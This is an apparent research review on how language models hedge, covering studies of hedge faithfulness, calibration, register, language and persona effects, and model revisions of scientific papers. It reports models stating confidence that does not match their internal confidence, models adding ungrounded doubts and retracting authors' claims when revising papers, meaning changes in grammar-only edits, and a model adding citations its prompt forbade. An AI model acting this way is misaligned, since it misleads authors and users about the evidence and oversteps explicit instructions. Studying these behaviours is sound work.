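With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models in the 2024 study never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised scores only in some cases. The highest score was 0.70, by Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure people and works, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. The models often hedged when they were confident and answered without hedging when they were uncertain.

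*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. It can also handle longer answers, because the judge checks each claim against the whole of every new response. A response that neither supports nor contradicts the claim counts as half a contradiction. Simple requests to express uncertainty again helped little. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, so at least part of the failure comes from how models word their answers.

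Sampling measures how repeatable an answer is, which is not quite what people mean by being sure. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it 20 times out of 20 and get a confidence of 1. The estimate is also rough for any single answer. With 20 samples and a true confidence of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.10, so the estimate could easily be 0.60 or 0.80. Averages over hundreds of answers are much more precise.

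The judge adds some error too, mostly in rating decisiveness. When Liu and Cohan checked 300 examples, the judge's verdicts on contradictions were 98% accurate. Its decisiveness ratings for 800 texts had a correlation of only 0.68 with human ratings. A low faithfulness score can therefore mean that the model chose the wrong hedge or that the judge misrated it.

### The confidence behind each marker

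Liu and Cohan published a test in May 2026 that doesn't need a decisiveness rating. For each epistemic marker, they calculated how confident the model was, on average, when it used that marker:

marker internal confidence = sum of the confidence in each sentence with the marker ÷ number of those sentences

If "probably" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its marker internal confidence is the average, 0.75, though the researchers required at least ten sentences per marker. They treated the absence of a hedge as its own marker and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

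Four of their seven metrics matter most here:

- The within-task error takes a marker's value from one set of questions and measures how far it is from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset. Zero is perfect.
- The cross-task error does the same with new sentences from a different dataset.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the marker values within a dataset, divided by their mean. A low spread means that the model uses different hedges at nearly the same level of confidence.
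- The rank correlation compares the order of the markers in two datasets. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The table gives results for five of the models and the median of all 13. The last column shows the rank correlation recalculated without the unhedged sentences.

| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Rank correlation | Without unhedged sentences |
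|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Median of 13 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.39 |

In every model, the markers had more consistent meanings within a task than across tasks. The within-task errors are quite small, given that some of the error is noise from using 20 samples.

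The rank correlations are high when unhedged sentences are included, but removing those sentences lowers the correlation in 11 of the 13 models, often by half or more. Much of the original correlation came from the distinction between hedged and unhedged sentences, which most models made consistently. They were far less consistent about what each hedge meant.

The values for Qwen3-32B show what this looks like for individual words:

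| Marker | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (often obscure facts) | MMLU (academic subjects) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was much higher when it wrote "possibly" on a science exam than when it wrote "probably" on a hard factual question. Within three of the four datasets, confidence was higher with "probably" and "likely" than with "might" and "possibly", so the model seems to have had roughly two levels of hedge. On SimpleQA, though, confidence was highest with "might".

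Larger models within a family generally had smaller errors, but their hedges were no easier to tell apart. The spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the 13 models and tended to be lower in the more accurate ones.

### Markers tied to accuracy

The 2025 study *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* had already run a similar analysis using accuracy instead of confidence. It defines a marker's value as the percentage of answers containing the marker that are correct, and calculates these values for seven models on seven datasets covering common knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law.

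| Average over seven models | 2025 study |
|---|---|
| Calibration error within a dataset | 8.2 points |
| Calibration error across datasets | 17.7 points |
| Calibration error of stated numbers | 16.6 points |
| Rank correlation across datasets | 0.21 |

The comparison in the first row, where the models' stated percentages were off by twice as much as their hedges, is biased towards the hedges. The researchers learned each marker's value from training questions with known answers, but took the stated percentages at face value. When a marker's value came from a different dataset, the hedges lost their advantage. Even within a dataset, GPT-4o's stated percentages were slightly better than its markers.

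Both studies found that the accuracy associated with each hedge is stable within a task but shifts between tasks. A model whose hedges carry no information could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions and 50% of trivia questions correctly, and picks its hedges at random. Answers with any given hedge would be right about 90% of the time in science, so accuracy values estimated from one batch of science questions would predict the next almost perfectly. On trivia, the same values would be off by about 40 points.

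The rank correlation is less misleading because it doesn't depend on a dataset's overall difficulty. It would be about zero for the model with the die. The 2025 study found an average of 0.21, which is only slightly better. That average did not change when the study kept only markers with at least 100 uses, so rare markers don't explain the low value. A marker's accuracy also correlated at 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, which suggests that marker accuracy largely reflected how hard the questions were.

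In both kinds of study, it would help to have a simple baseline that ignores the hedges and predicts the dataset's average accuracy or confidence for every answer. If adding the hedges doesn't improve the predictions, they carry no information about individual answers.

### A private scale of hedges

One objection to tests of faithfulness is that they hold models to human usage. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is quite sure. A judge who reads "perhaps" as doubt would call that unfaithful, but the word would still be informative to anyone who knew how the model used it. Both marker studies began from this objection, so they estimate the value of each marker from the model's own answers.

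There is some evidence that GPT-4o's hedges on school maths problems carried a little information about accuracy, but in the opposite direction from how people read them. Human readings of the hedges predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance (0.5). Reversing the scale would give 0.59, about as good as the scores that Duan and colleagues fitted to the model's own answers.

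They also found that scores fitted to one model's answers worked fairly well on another's, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72 on science questions. GPT-4o's fitted scores reached 0.70, slightly better than the 0.66 and 0.65 of two standard measures based on the probability of a single answer. So models seem to share some habits that differ from those of people.

However, Duan and colleagues fitted and tested their scores on questions from the same datasets, where a private scale should work best. Liu and Cohan's results are evidence against a scale that holds for all questions. The value of "probably" for Qwen3-32B moved from 0.58 to 0.96 when the questions changed, which should not happen if the word had a fixed private meaning for the model.

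A weaker version of the objection still stands. A model could use hedges relative to the task, much as a teacher's "good" means something different for a beginner than for an advanced student. The hedges would then keep the same order from task to task even as their values shifted. Llama 3.3 70B and the small Qwen3-1.7B fit this description, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.78 among hedges alone, but most of the other models don't.

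A company could build a table of marker values for one narrow use, such as answering questions about its own products, and update it whenever the model or the questions change. Estimating marker accuracy takes a few hundred questions with known answers. Estimating marker confidence doesn't require known answers, but it takes about 20 extra responses per question.

### The instruction to use one marker

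Models hedge so rarely by default that both marker studies instructed them to hedge. The 2025 study required exactly one marker in every answer. Liu and Cohan allowed at most one marker per sentence and told models to hedge their answers precisely when conveying uncertainty.

These instructions make the analysis cleaner, because when a sentence has two hedges, it is unclear which one expresses the doubt. To check whether the limit was artificial, Liu and Cohan removed it for three models, which then typically averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 markers per sentence. These averages are close to one, but at 1.4, a fair number of sentences could have two or more. Neither study shows whether a model uses stacked hedges, such as "may indicate", sensibly.

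The bigger problem is that the prompts may produce hedges even when the model's confidence is high. Liu and Cohan ask for "only your hedged answer" in their prompt, which a model could easily interpret as an instruction to hedge every answer. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "likely" that the gas in fizzy drinks is carbon dioxide and "uncertain" where a handball player was born, though its measured confidence was 1.00 in both cases. Such forced hedges would make the values of all the markers more similar, so the prompt may cause some of the poor discrimination between them.

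Liu and Cohan also tried a different prompt, which told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. The hedges became even harder to tell apart, and in Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. But similar prompts improved faithfulness in the study by Liu and colleagues, which used human readings of the words. A prompt can evidently make a model's wording more suitable for human readers without making the model itself distinguish more clearly between hedges.

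Unprompted hedges might be rarer and more meaningful than prompted ones, or they might be habits left over from training. The *Wrong with Confidence* results are the better guide to what ordinary users see, because those models were not told to hedge. A researcher who wants to compare prompted and unprompted hedges should ask the same questions with and without the instruction to hedge, and check that accuracy stays the same.

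### Running both tests on the same answers

The accuracy and confidence tests are most useful together. Sadi and colleagues planned to check consistency by asking their questions repeatedly, but they didn't run that part, so we can't tell whether the models were confident in the 75.3% of wrong answers that had no hedge.

A combined study would need these steps:

1. Ask each question once, without mentioning uncertainty, and save the full answer.
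2. Ask it 20 more times with the same wording and estimate the confidence.
3. Mark each original answer right or wrong, with refusals and requests for clarification in a category of their own.
4. Label the hedges without looking at the accuracy or the confidence.
5. Calculate the AUROC of the hedges, and then the AUROC of the sampled confidence on the same answers.
6. Sort the wrong answers without a hedge by confidence.

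The fifth step gives a fairer comparison than scores from other papers. If confidence reaches 0.80 and hedges reach 0.56 on the same answers, the model's wording leaves out much of the information in its repeated answers. If confidence reaches only 0.58, better wording could not have helped much.

In the sixth step, unhedged wrong answers with low confidence are cases where the model failed to express its uncertainty, which training or prompting might fix. Yona and colleagues call those with high confidence "honest mistakes", and only better knowledge will remove them. For example, if 75 of 100 wrong answers have no hedge and the model was confident in 60 of those, perfectly faithful hedging would flag only 15 more errors.

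The answers are not independent, because five models given the same 142 questions will tend to fail on the same ones, so margins of error should come from resampling whole questions rather than individual answers. Researchers should also calculate the AUROC for each model separately. Gemma 4 31B hedged about 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super about 18%, and pooling models with such different hedging rates can hide a useful signal in one of them or create a false one overall.

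## Changing register and framing while the question stays the same

To show that register itself changes a model's hedging, a researcher has to ask the same questions in each register and measure hedging and accuracy separately.

### The register experiment

The best questions have short answers that a program can check. Each question appears in every register, for example:

- Casual: "hey quick q, what temp does toluene boil at"
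- Formal: "Please state the temperature at which toluene boils."

The formal and casual versions of a question should differ only in tone. Adding "at atmospheric pressure" to the formal version would supply information that the casual one lacks, and adding "please be careful" would introduce a request for caution.

A user can also request a register for the answer that differs from the register of the question, as in "Reply in the style of a journal article". A model might hedge because the user sounds formal or because journal articles contain hedges, and a researcher can separate these causes only by varying the two registers independently.

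Each register needs several prompt wordings, because a quirk of one prompt could otherwise look like an effect of register. For this reason, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares human and model writing in registers from conversation to research papers, tests four alternative versions of its prompts.

The researcher should also check that the answers differ in register, because a model may reply to everyone in the same polished prose. A language model can rate formality fairly consistently. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a model rated 120 texts using three versions of the instructions, and the scores from any two versions correlated at between 0.77 and 0.94.

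A grading model could make the more hedged register look less accurate. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of job interview answers, all seven graders marked hedged answers down. It is safer to extract the bare answer, here about 111 °C, and compare it with the answer key.

The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a hedge:

log [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] = β₀ + β₁ × *F* + β₂ × *W* + β₃ × *F* × *W* + *u* + *v*

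Here *h* is the probability that an answer contains a hedge. *F* is 1 in the formal register and 0 in the casual one, and *W* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The random effects *u* and *v* take a different value for each question and each model, because some questions and models attract more hedges than others. The other terms have these meanings:

- β₁ is the effect of the formal register on right answers.
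- β₂ is the extra hedging of wrong answers in the casual register.
- β₃, the interaction, is how much that extra hedging changes in the formal register.

Sadi and colleagues used random effects of this kind. Removing the subject of a question multiplied the odds of an error by 1.69 in their pooled data but by 4.12 in their regression. The regression figure describes the change for a single question, and it is so much larger because some questions were far harder than others. Both figures are valid, but comparing one study's pooled ratio with another's regression ratio would be misleading.

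The equation above also assumes that register affects every model equally. A researcher with many models can let the effect vary between them, but with only five or so, it is better to fit the equation to each model separately and publish all the results.

### A uniform shift or better-placed hedges

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in each register. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its accuracy is 70% in both, but it hedges 15% of its answers in the casual register and 40% in the formal one. The extra hedges could be spread evenly or fall mostly on wrong answers:

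| | Casual | Formal, uniform shift | Formal, better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All answers with a hedge | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22% | 47% | 75% |
| AUROC of the hedges | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Error rate of unhedged answers | 27.5% | 26.5% | 12.5% |

In the uniform shift, the formal register adds 25 percentage points to the hedging rate of both right and wrong answers. The AUROC, which measures how well hedges separate wrong answers from right ones, doesn't change. A user who trusted only the unhedged answers would be wrong about as often as before, but less than half as often with better-placed hedges.

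The regression can mislead here because it compares odds, not percentage points. In the casual register, the odds of a hedge are 2.07 times as high for a wrong answer as for a right one. After the uniform shift they are only 1.51 times as high, so β₃ is negative, as if the hedges had become less informative. For β₃ to be zero, the model would have to hedge about 35% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to nearly 18. Researchers should decide in advance whether "uniform" refers to percentage points or odds, and publish all four hedging rates so that readers can calculate both.

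It takes more data to detect a change in which answers a model hedges than to detect a rise in how often it hedges. With 1,000 questions per register, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the rise in overall hedging but about 9 for the change in the gap between hedging rates on right and wrong answers. With 100 questions per register, the margins are about 12 and 27 points.

Whether accuracy is equal also needs checking, because the model could get different questions right in each register. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays at 70%, and the margin of error for the difference is about 2 points. With 100 questions and five changes each way, the margin would be about 6 points, which is too wide to conclude that accuracy is the same in both registers.

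Those changed answers also complicate the regression, because register partly determines which answers are wrong. A useful check is to repeat the analysis using only the questions the model got right in both registers or wrong in both.

### Why "I think" can increase without more commitment

Framing can change a model's wording even when the topic stays exactly the same. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, introduced a benchmark in July 2026 with 104 items, ranging from how enzymes work to whether freedom matters more than security. They gave eight models every item in five phrasings:

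| Phrasing | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | the model's "take" |
| Expert opinion | what mainstream experts generally hold |
| Personal position | the model's own position, "as an agent with your own views" |
| Range of views | a map of existing opinions |
| Disagreement | whether the model agrees that the answer is fairly clear-cut |

One measure counts phrases that attribute a view to someone. First-person markers include "I think" and "in my view", and third-party markers include "experts argue" and "studies suggest":

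attribution rate = first-person markers ÷ (first-person markers + third-party markers)

The other measure looks at whole sentences. Two judge models label each one as the speaker's own stance, a report of facts or other people's views, or filler. A label counts only if both judges agree:

stance content density = stance sentences ÷ (stance sentences + reporting sentences)

An answer with one "I think", one "studies suggest", one stance sentence and four reporting sentences has an attribution rate of 0.5 and a stance content density of 0.2. Deleting "studies suggest" raises the attribution rate to 1, although the answer contains no new stance. Adding "I think" to "most economists support it" also raises the rate, although the sentence still mainly reports what economists believe.

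The table shows how much each measure rose when the prompt asked for a personal position instead of expert opinion.

| Model | Attribution rate | Stance content density |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.000 | +0.552 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.982 | +0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.975 | +0.523 |
| GLM-5 | +0.910 | +0.393 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.571 | +0.382 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.636 | +0.365 |
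| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.438 | +0.225 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.471 | +0.091 |

First-person wording and commitment both rose in all eight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a model that changed its vocabulary but committed only a little more. Still, the models ranked in almost the same order on both measures (correlation 0.95), so a model that switched to first-person wording usually committed more as well.

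Models also took positions without saying "I think". With the neutral phrasing, most had an attribution rate near zero but a stance content density between 0.27 and 0.48. Asking for a range of views lowered both measures about as much as asking for expert opinion did. The disagreement prompt was nearly as effective at eliciting positions as a direct request, and several models produced more stance content with it than with the direct request.

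If a hedge list includes "I think", the hedge count will rise whenever a user asks for an opinion, though the model may only be answering a different request. Stance content density can't replace a hedge count, because the judges treat hedged opinions such as "I would argue" as stance.

Liu and Ren did not score accuracy, and only 24 of the items are factual questions. They also had no human labels to check the judges against.

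### Neutral prompts and formal answers

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the setting of a task affects what models choose. Five models compared pairs of countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy, and had to pick a winner. The prompt asked for the comparison as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave no setting.

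An appendix reports hedge counts for the models' written reasoning, based on a list of 133 words such as "perhaps", "seems" and "might". The neutral prompts produced the most hedges, peaking at 1.81% of words in the answers about life expectancy. They also produced formal language, similar to that of the news articles and school essays. The Reddit posts and video scripts had five to ten times as many contractions.

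A prompt that specifies no style is therefore a poor substitute for an unmarked register. The school essays were the most formal texts in the study, yet they contained fewer hedges than the neutral answers. A researcher could conclude that formality reduces hedging by comparing only these two, or that it increases hedging by comparing only the neutral answers and the Reddit posts.

The task may explain some of the hedging in neutral answers. Models named a winner about 50–61% of the way through a news article but usually in the final third of a neutral answer, and a longer comparison gives more opportunities to use words like "perhaps". This can't be the whole explanation, because the winner also came late in the video scripts.

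Trhlik and colleagues checked whether prompt wording mattered as much as the setting. In Llama 3.3 70B, the setting significantly affected the choice of country in 37% of comparisons, and rewording affected it in 10%. These figures are for the choice of country, so hedging still needs a similar check.

The study did not hold accuracy fixed or score it, because most of the questions have no right answer. The life expectancy questions do, and the 15 countries make 105 pairs. The reasoning texts are public, so anyone could compare the models' choices with official figures to see whether the extra hedges in neutral answers came with more errors.

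*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, July 2026) covers eight genres, but it measures self-correction, not hedging. It counts phrases such as "This isn't a phone, it's a way of life" in texts by three Claude models and, for seven of the genres, by human writers. In speeches, the models used self-correction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the humans 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, the rates were 1.3 for the models and 8.2 for the humans. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

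The second difference may also be a measurement error. In a check on Italian texts, 82% of the detector's matches in model writing were correct, but only 17% in human writing. If the English detector made similar errors, the rates of correct matches in questions and answers would be about 1.1 and 1.4, which is almost no difference. Boggia divides each model rate by the human rate for the same genre. The same method would work for hedges if the detector is equally accurate on model and human writing.

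### Changing the language

The clearest evidence that hedging can change while accuracy barely does comes from comparing languages rather than registers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Ten examples in each prompt showed the models how to include an epistemic marker, and half expressed certainty. Human annotators then rated GPT-4o's markers as weak, moderate or strong.

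| Language | GPT-4o accuracy | Markers | Strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0% | 42% strong, 4% weak | 11% |
| French | 76.3% | 9% weak | 16% |
| German | 77.8% | 53% strong | 15% |
| Japanese | 77.1% | 59% weak | 15% |
| Mandarin | 75.8% | 80% strong | 18% |

GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese and Mandarin, yet most of its Japanese markers were weak and most of its Mandarin ones were strong. Linguists have found a broadly similar difference between human speakers of the two languages. GPT-4o's accuracy varied little across languages other than English, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 59% in English to 23% in German.

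The comparison also has weaknesses. Crowdworkers supplied the example phrases separately in each language, so GPT-4o may have copied differences between the examples. Different people rated the markers in each language, and the raters agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.26 and 0.45).

More hedging did not necessarily make readers more cautious. Bilingual participants relied more on marked answers in Japanese than in English, even when the markers were weak. The same increase in hedging may therefore have different effects on readers with different conventions.

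### Changing the persona or the field

Telling a model to play an expert or a layperson can also change its confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to adopt various personas and estimate how many of ten science questions they would get right. The models answered the questions separately. They predicted higher scores as experts and lower ones as laypeople, but their accuracy stayed roughly the same. This is consistent with framing affecting confidence independently of ability, although the models gave numbers rather than hedge words.

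Researchers can't assume that a persona leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas had a neutral or positive effect on most tasks, but Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks when it played a niche expert. Irrelevant personas often lowered accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes the effects on accuracy as small, varied and hard to predict.

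*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) links expert personas to more cautious language and longer answers. It attributes the apparent gains in expertise mostly to style, but that alone does not show that accuracy stayed the same.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in the same answers, presented either as their own or as the user's. Their confidence across four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own and from 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's. Because the answers were identical, correctness can't explain the difference between the two framings.

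The tone of a prompt can also raise stated confidence without making it more informative. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before questions and asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. All three raised the scores but weakened their correlation with the models' token probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation, but scores can't exceed 10, so the increase may have bunched them together and weakened it. The test measures how faithfully models express their internal confidence and doesn't show whether their accuracy changed.

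No one seems to have published a comparison of hedging in medicine, law and physics at equal accuracy, or to have varied only the formality of a question and reported both hedging and accuracy.

The closest study by field, *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), measures whether models change their answers after seeing disagreement labelled as an expert's. Accuracy was not fixed during this test:

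| Field | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 87.3% | 79.3% | 22.7% |
| Science | 86.0% | 82.8% | 8.8% |
| Law | 85.9% | 77.0% | 18.7% |

The first answers, however, were almost equally accurate in all three fields, so a researcher could ask for a sentence of explanation with each one and compare the number of hedges between fields with little difference in accuracy.

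### Other reasons for a change in hedging

Longer answers have more room for hedges. When Sadi and colleagues asked medical questions, the answers averaged 188 words if the question didn't say who was asking and 268 words if it came from a self-described physician. If hedges occurred randomly at a constant rate of 5 per 1,000 words, this difference in length alone would raise the share of answers with at least one hedge from 61% to 74%. Researchers should also report hedges per word, or limit every answer to the same length.

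Questions are harder in some fields than in others. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o got 96% of college biology questions right but only 59% of college chemistry questions. More hedging in chemistry could therefore be justified by the model's lower accuracy. To control for this, the researcher can match questions by difficulty, using accuracy from a separate run, or include difficulty in the regression.

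Medical answers also contain safety advice. Sadi and colleagues found a safety caveat in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 99.2% of those to patients and 94.4% of those to physicians. The patient's message mentioned a new prescription even when the question was about ladders, so the prescription may have prompted the caveats. The researchers did not score accuracy in this part of the study.

In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), each additional hedging phrase was associated with a safety score about 2.4 points higher on a 15-point scale. Many lists of hedges include phrases like "It may be worth seeing a doctor", but this phrase expresses no doubt about the medical facts. Coders should label such advice separately from hedges on the answer itself.

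Developers may train models to be cautious in one particular field. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes training a model on medical questions by scoring its answers against a list of criteria. For a question about saffron tea and mild depression, an answer gains 7 points for discussing the trials while preserving uncertainty, and loses 10 for claiming that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. If a model hedges more in medicine than in law, the cause could be this kind of post-training rather than the conventions of medical journals.

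Casual and formal messages can differ in emotion as well as tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and colleagues (2025) in which models were less likely to explain probabilities to users who sounded anxious. Researchers should therefore make every casual message sound relaxed, or vary anxiety separately.

When a prompt asks for caution, as in an instruction to act as a careful reviewer, the model should hedge more because it was told to. To separate this effect from that of register, the researcher can ask each question casually and formally, each with and without an explicit request to mention any doubts. Comparing the two versions without the request shows the effect of register alone, and comparing the two casual versions shows how much hedging the request adds.

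## Testing how models hedge when they revise and summarise science

When a model revises or summarises a paper, a researcher can compare each claim with the original, see whether the model weakened, strengthened or broadened it, and check in the paper whether the change was justified. When a model answers a question, the researcher can compare its hedges only with an answer key or with the model's other answers.

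Models hedge both too much and too little. Recent GPT models often add doubts when they revise a paper, and many models leave out the limits of a finding when they summarise a paper.

### Revisions that add doubt

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when an author asks a model to prepare a paper for review. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release. Each paragraph compared the paper with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed what they meant.

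Twelve models rewrote every paragraph. Eight were GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and four came from other companies. The prompt named a top conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review". The models received only the paragraph and a phrase describing its place in the paper.

Liao and colleagues call writing defensive when it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the writer had. To measure this, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each sentence with that material and gave it one of seven labels:

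| Label | What the sentence does | Ungrounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | denies that the results establish something | yes |
| Ungrounded doubt | raises a limitation or missing check that the source doesn't mention | yes |
| Grounded limitation | states a limitation or poor result that the source reports | no |
| Generic scope | restricts a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them | yes |
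| Future work | proposes further research | no |
| Claim | states a result, interpretation or contribution | no |
| Other | gives background or describes a procedure | no |

A sentence that fits several labels gets the one nearest the top. The main measure is then:

rate of ungrounded qualifications = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded label ÷ words)

A list of hedge words would miss much of this. For example, the sentence "These gains do not by themselves establish that the method generalises" contains no word from either hedge list compared earlier. Jang and colleagues list "establish" as an assertive word, so they could count the sentence as confident. Hubarava and Ineichen, who also counted hedges in abstracts, acknowledge that such counts don't capture what a phrase does in context.

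For the second measure, the coder listed 482 claims in the originals and recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped them, or limited them to the tested settings. Liao and colleagues call a claim softened if the rewrite weakened it or limited it to the tested settings. A rewrite retracts a claim if it denies that the original claim holds or that its authors have shown it.

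| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, result analysis | Same, all paragraphs | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.48 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 1.30 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
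| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

In result analysis, GPT-6-astra added an ungrounded qualification about every 77 words. The authors' rate of 0.04 amounts to about one sentence across all 20 paragraphs, and Claude's rate of 0.08 to about two, so the difference between those two rates is not meaningful.

The comparison between companies is a little uneven, because the newer GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking. But the gap remained when Claude ran with extended thinking. With a similar prompt, Claude's rate over all paragraphs was 0.11 and GPT-6-astra's was 0.72.

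The sentence labels seem reliable. When the researchers planted 441 sentences of known type in the originals, the coder caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences. Whether a rewrite had retracted a claim was harder to judge. Two other models' agreement with the coder had kappas of only 0.35 and 0.71, although, like the coder, both found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

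In a separate task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a fact sheet for each of 16 papers. Each sheet listed every result, including unfavourable ones, but left out the authors' interpretations. GPT-6-astra wrote 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words of discussion, and no other model exceeded 0.22. The prompt named a top conference but didn't mention reviewers, so GPT-6-astra adds these qualifications even without a hint of criticism.

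### Nine ways to ask for a revision

The model may be adding caution to correct authors who claimed too much, or to head off the objections of an imagined reviewer. To separate these explanations, Liao and colleagues varied the request but kept the paragraphs the same. The table lists the nine prompts and how each affected the authors' claims in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

| Prompt | Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
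|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| P2 | Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| P3 | Polish it for a top conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| P4 | Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| P5 | Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| P6 | Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| P7 | Make it hold up under review by harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% |
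| P8 | Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| P9 | State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

(P4 to P9 also describe the paper as a submission to a top conference.)

No model added ungrounded qualifications when asked to polish a text, even when the prompt mentioned a top conference. Models added the most when the prompt named a reviewer's concerns. About four fifths of GPT-6-astra's rewrites then contained at least one ungrounded qualification, as did about a third of Claude Opus 5.5's. Asking for acceptance had a much smaller effect, so high stakes alone don't explain the behaviour.

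A model can add qualifications even when the prompt doesn't mention reviewers. When the researchers asked GPT-6-astra only for scientific accuracy, its rate was 0.61 per 100 words, compared with 0.77 in a fresh run of the peer-review prompt. Asking it to match each claim to the evidence lowered the rate to 0.39, still about ten times the authors' own rate. The same request made no real difference in GPT-5.5. Any request to check the claims therefore seems to trigger most of the qualifications, and mentioning reviewers' concerns adds more.

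One possible reason is that the models saw only one paragraph. A model that has to judge whether a claim is supported without seeing the evidence can do little except qualify the claim or leave it unchanged. Giving the model the whole paper would test this, but Liao and colleagues did not try it.

Even when asked only to polish, models softened 3–11% of claims. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of human essays when the prompt allowed only grammar edits.

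Retractions were much more common in another experiment, in which each model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a reviewer and then revised the paragraph to address them. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18.3% and GPT-6-astra 25.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt said that no new experiments were possible, so the models could answer a criticism only by changing the wording. The task therefore called for some added caution, but Claude's result shows that it didn't require retractions.

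By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length. Between the first and third rounds, GPT-6-astra's ungrounded qualifications fell from 1.87 to 1.67 per 100 words but rose from 4.6 to 5.2 per paragraph, so reporting only the rate per 100 words would make the problem appear to shrink. In the later rounds, Claude added citations to work published after the paper, although the prompt forbade new citations.

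### Checking the changes against the full papers

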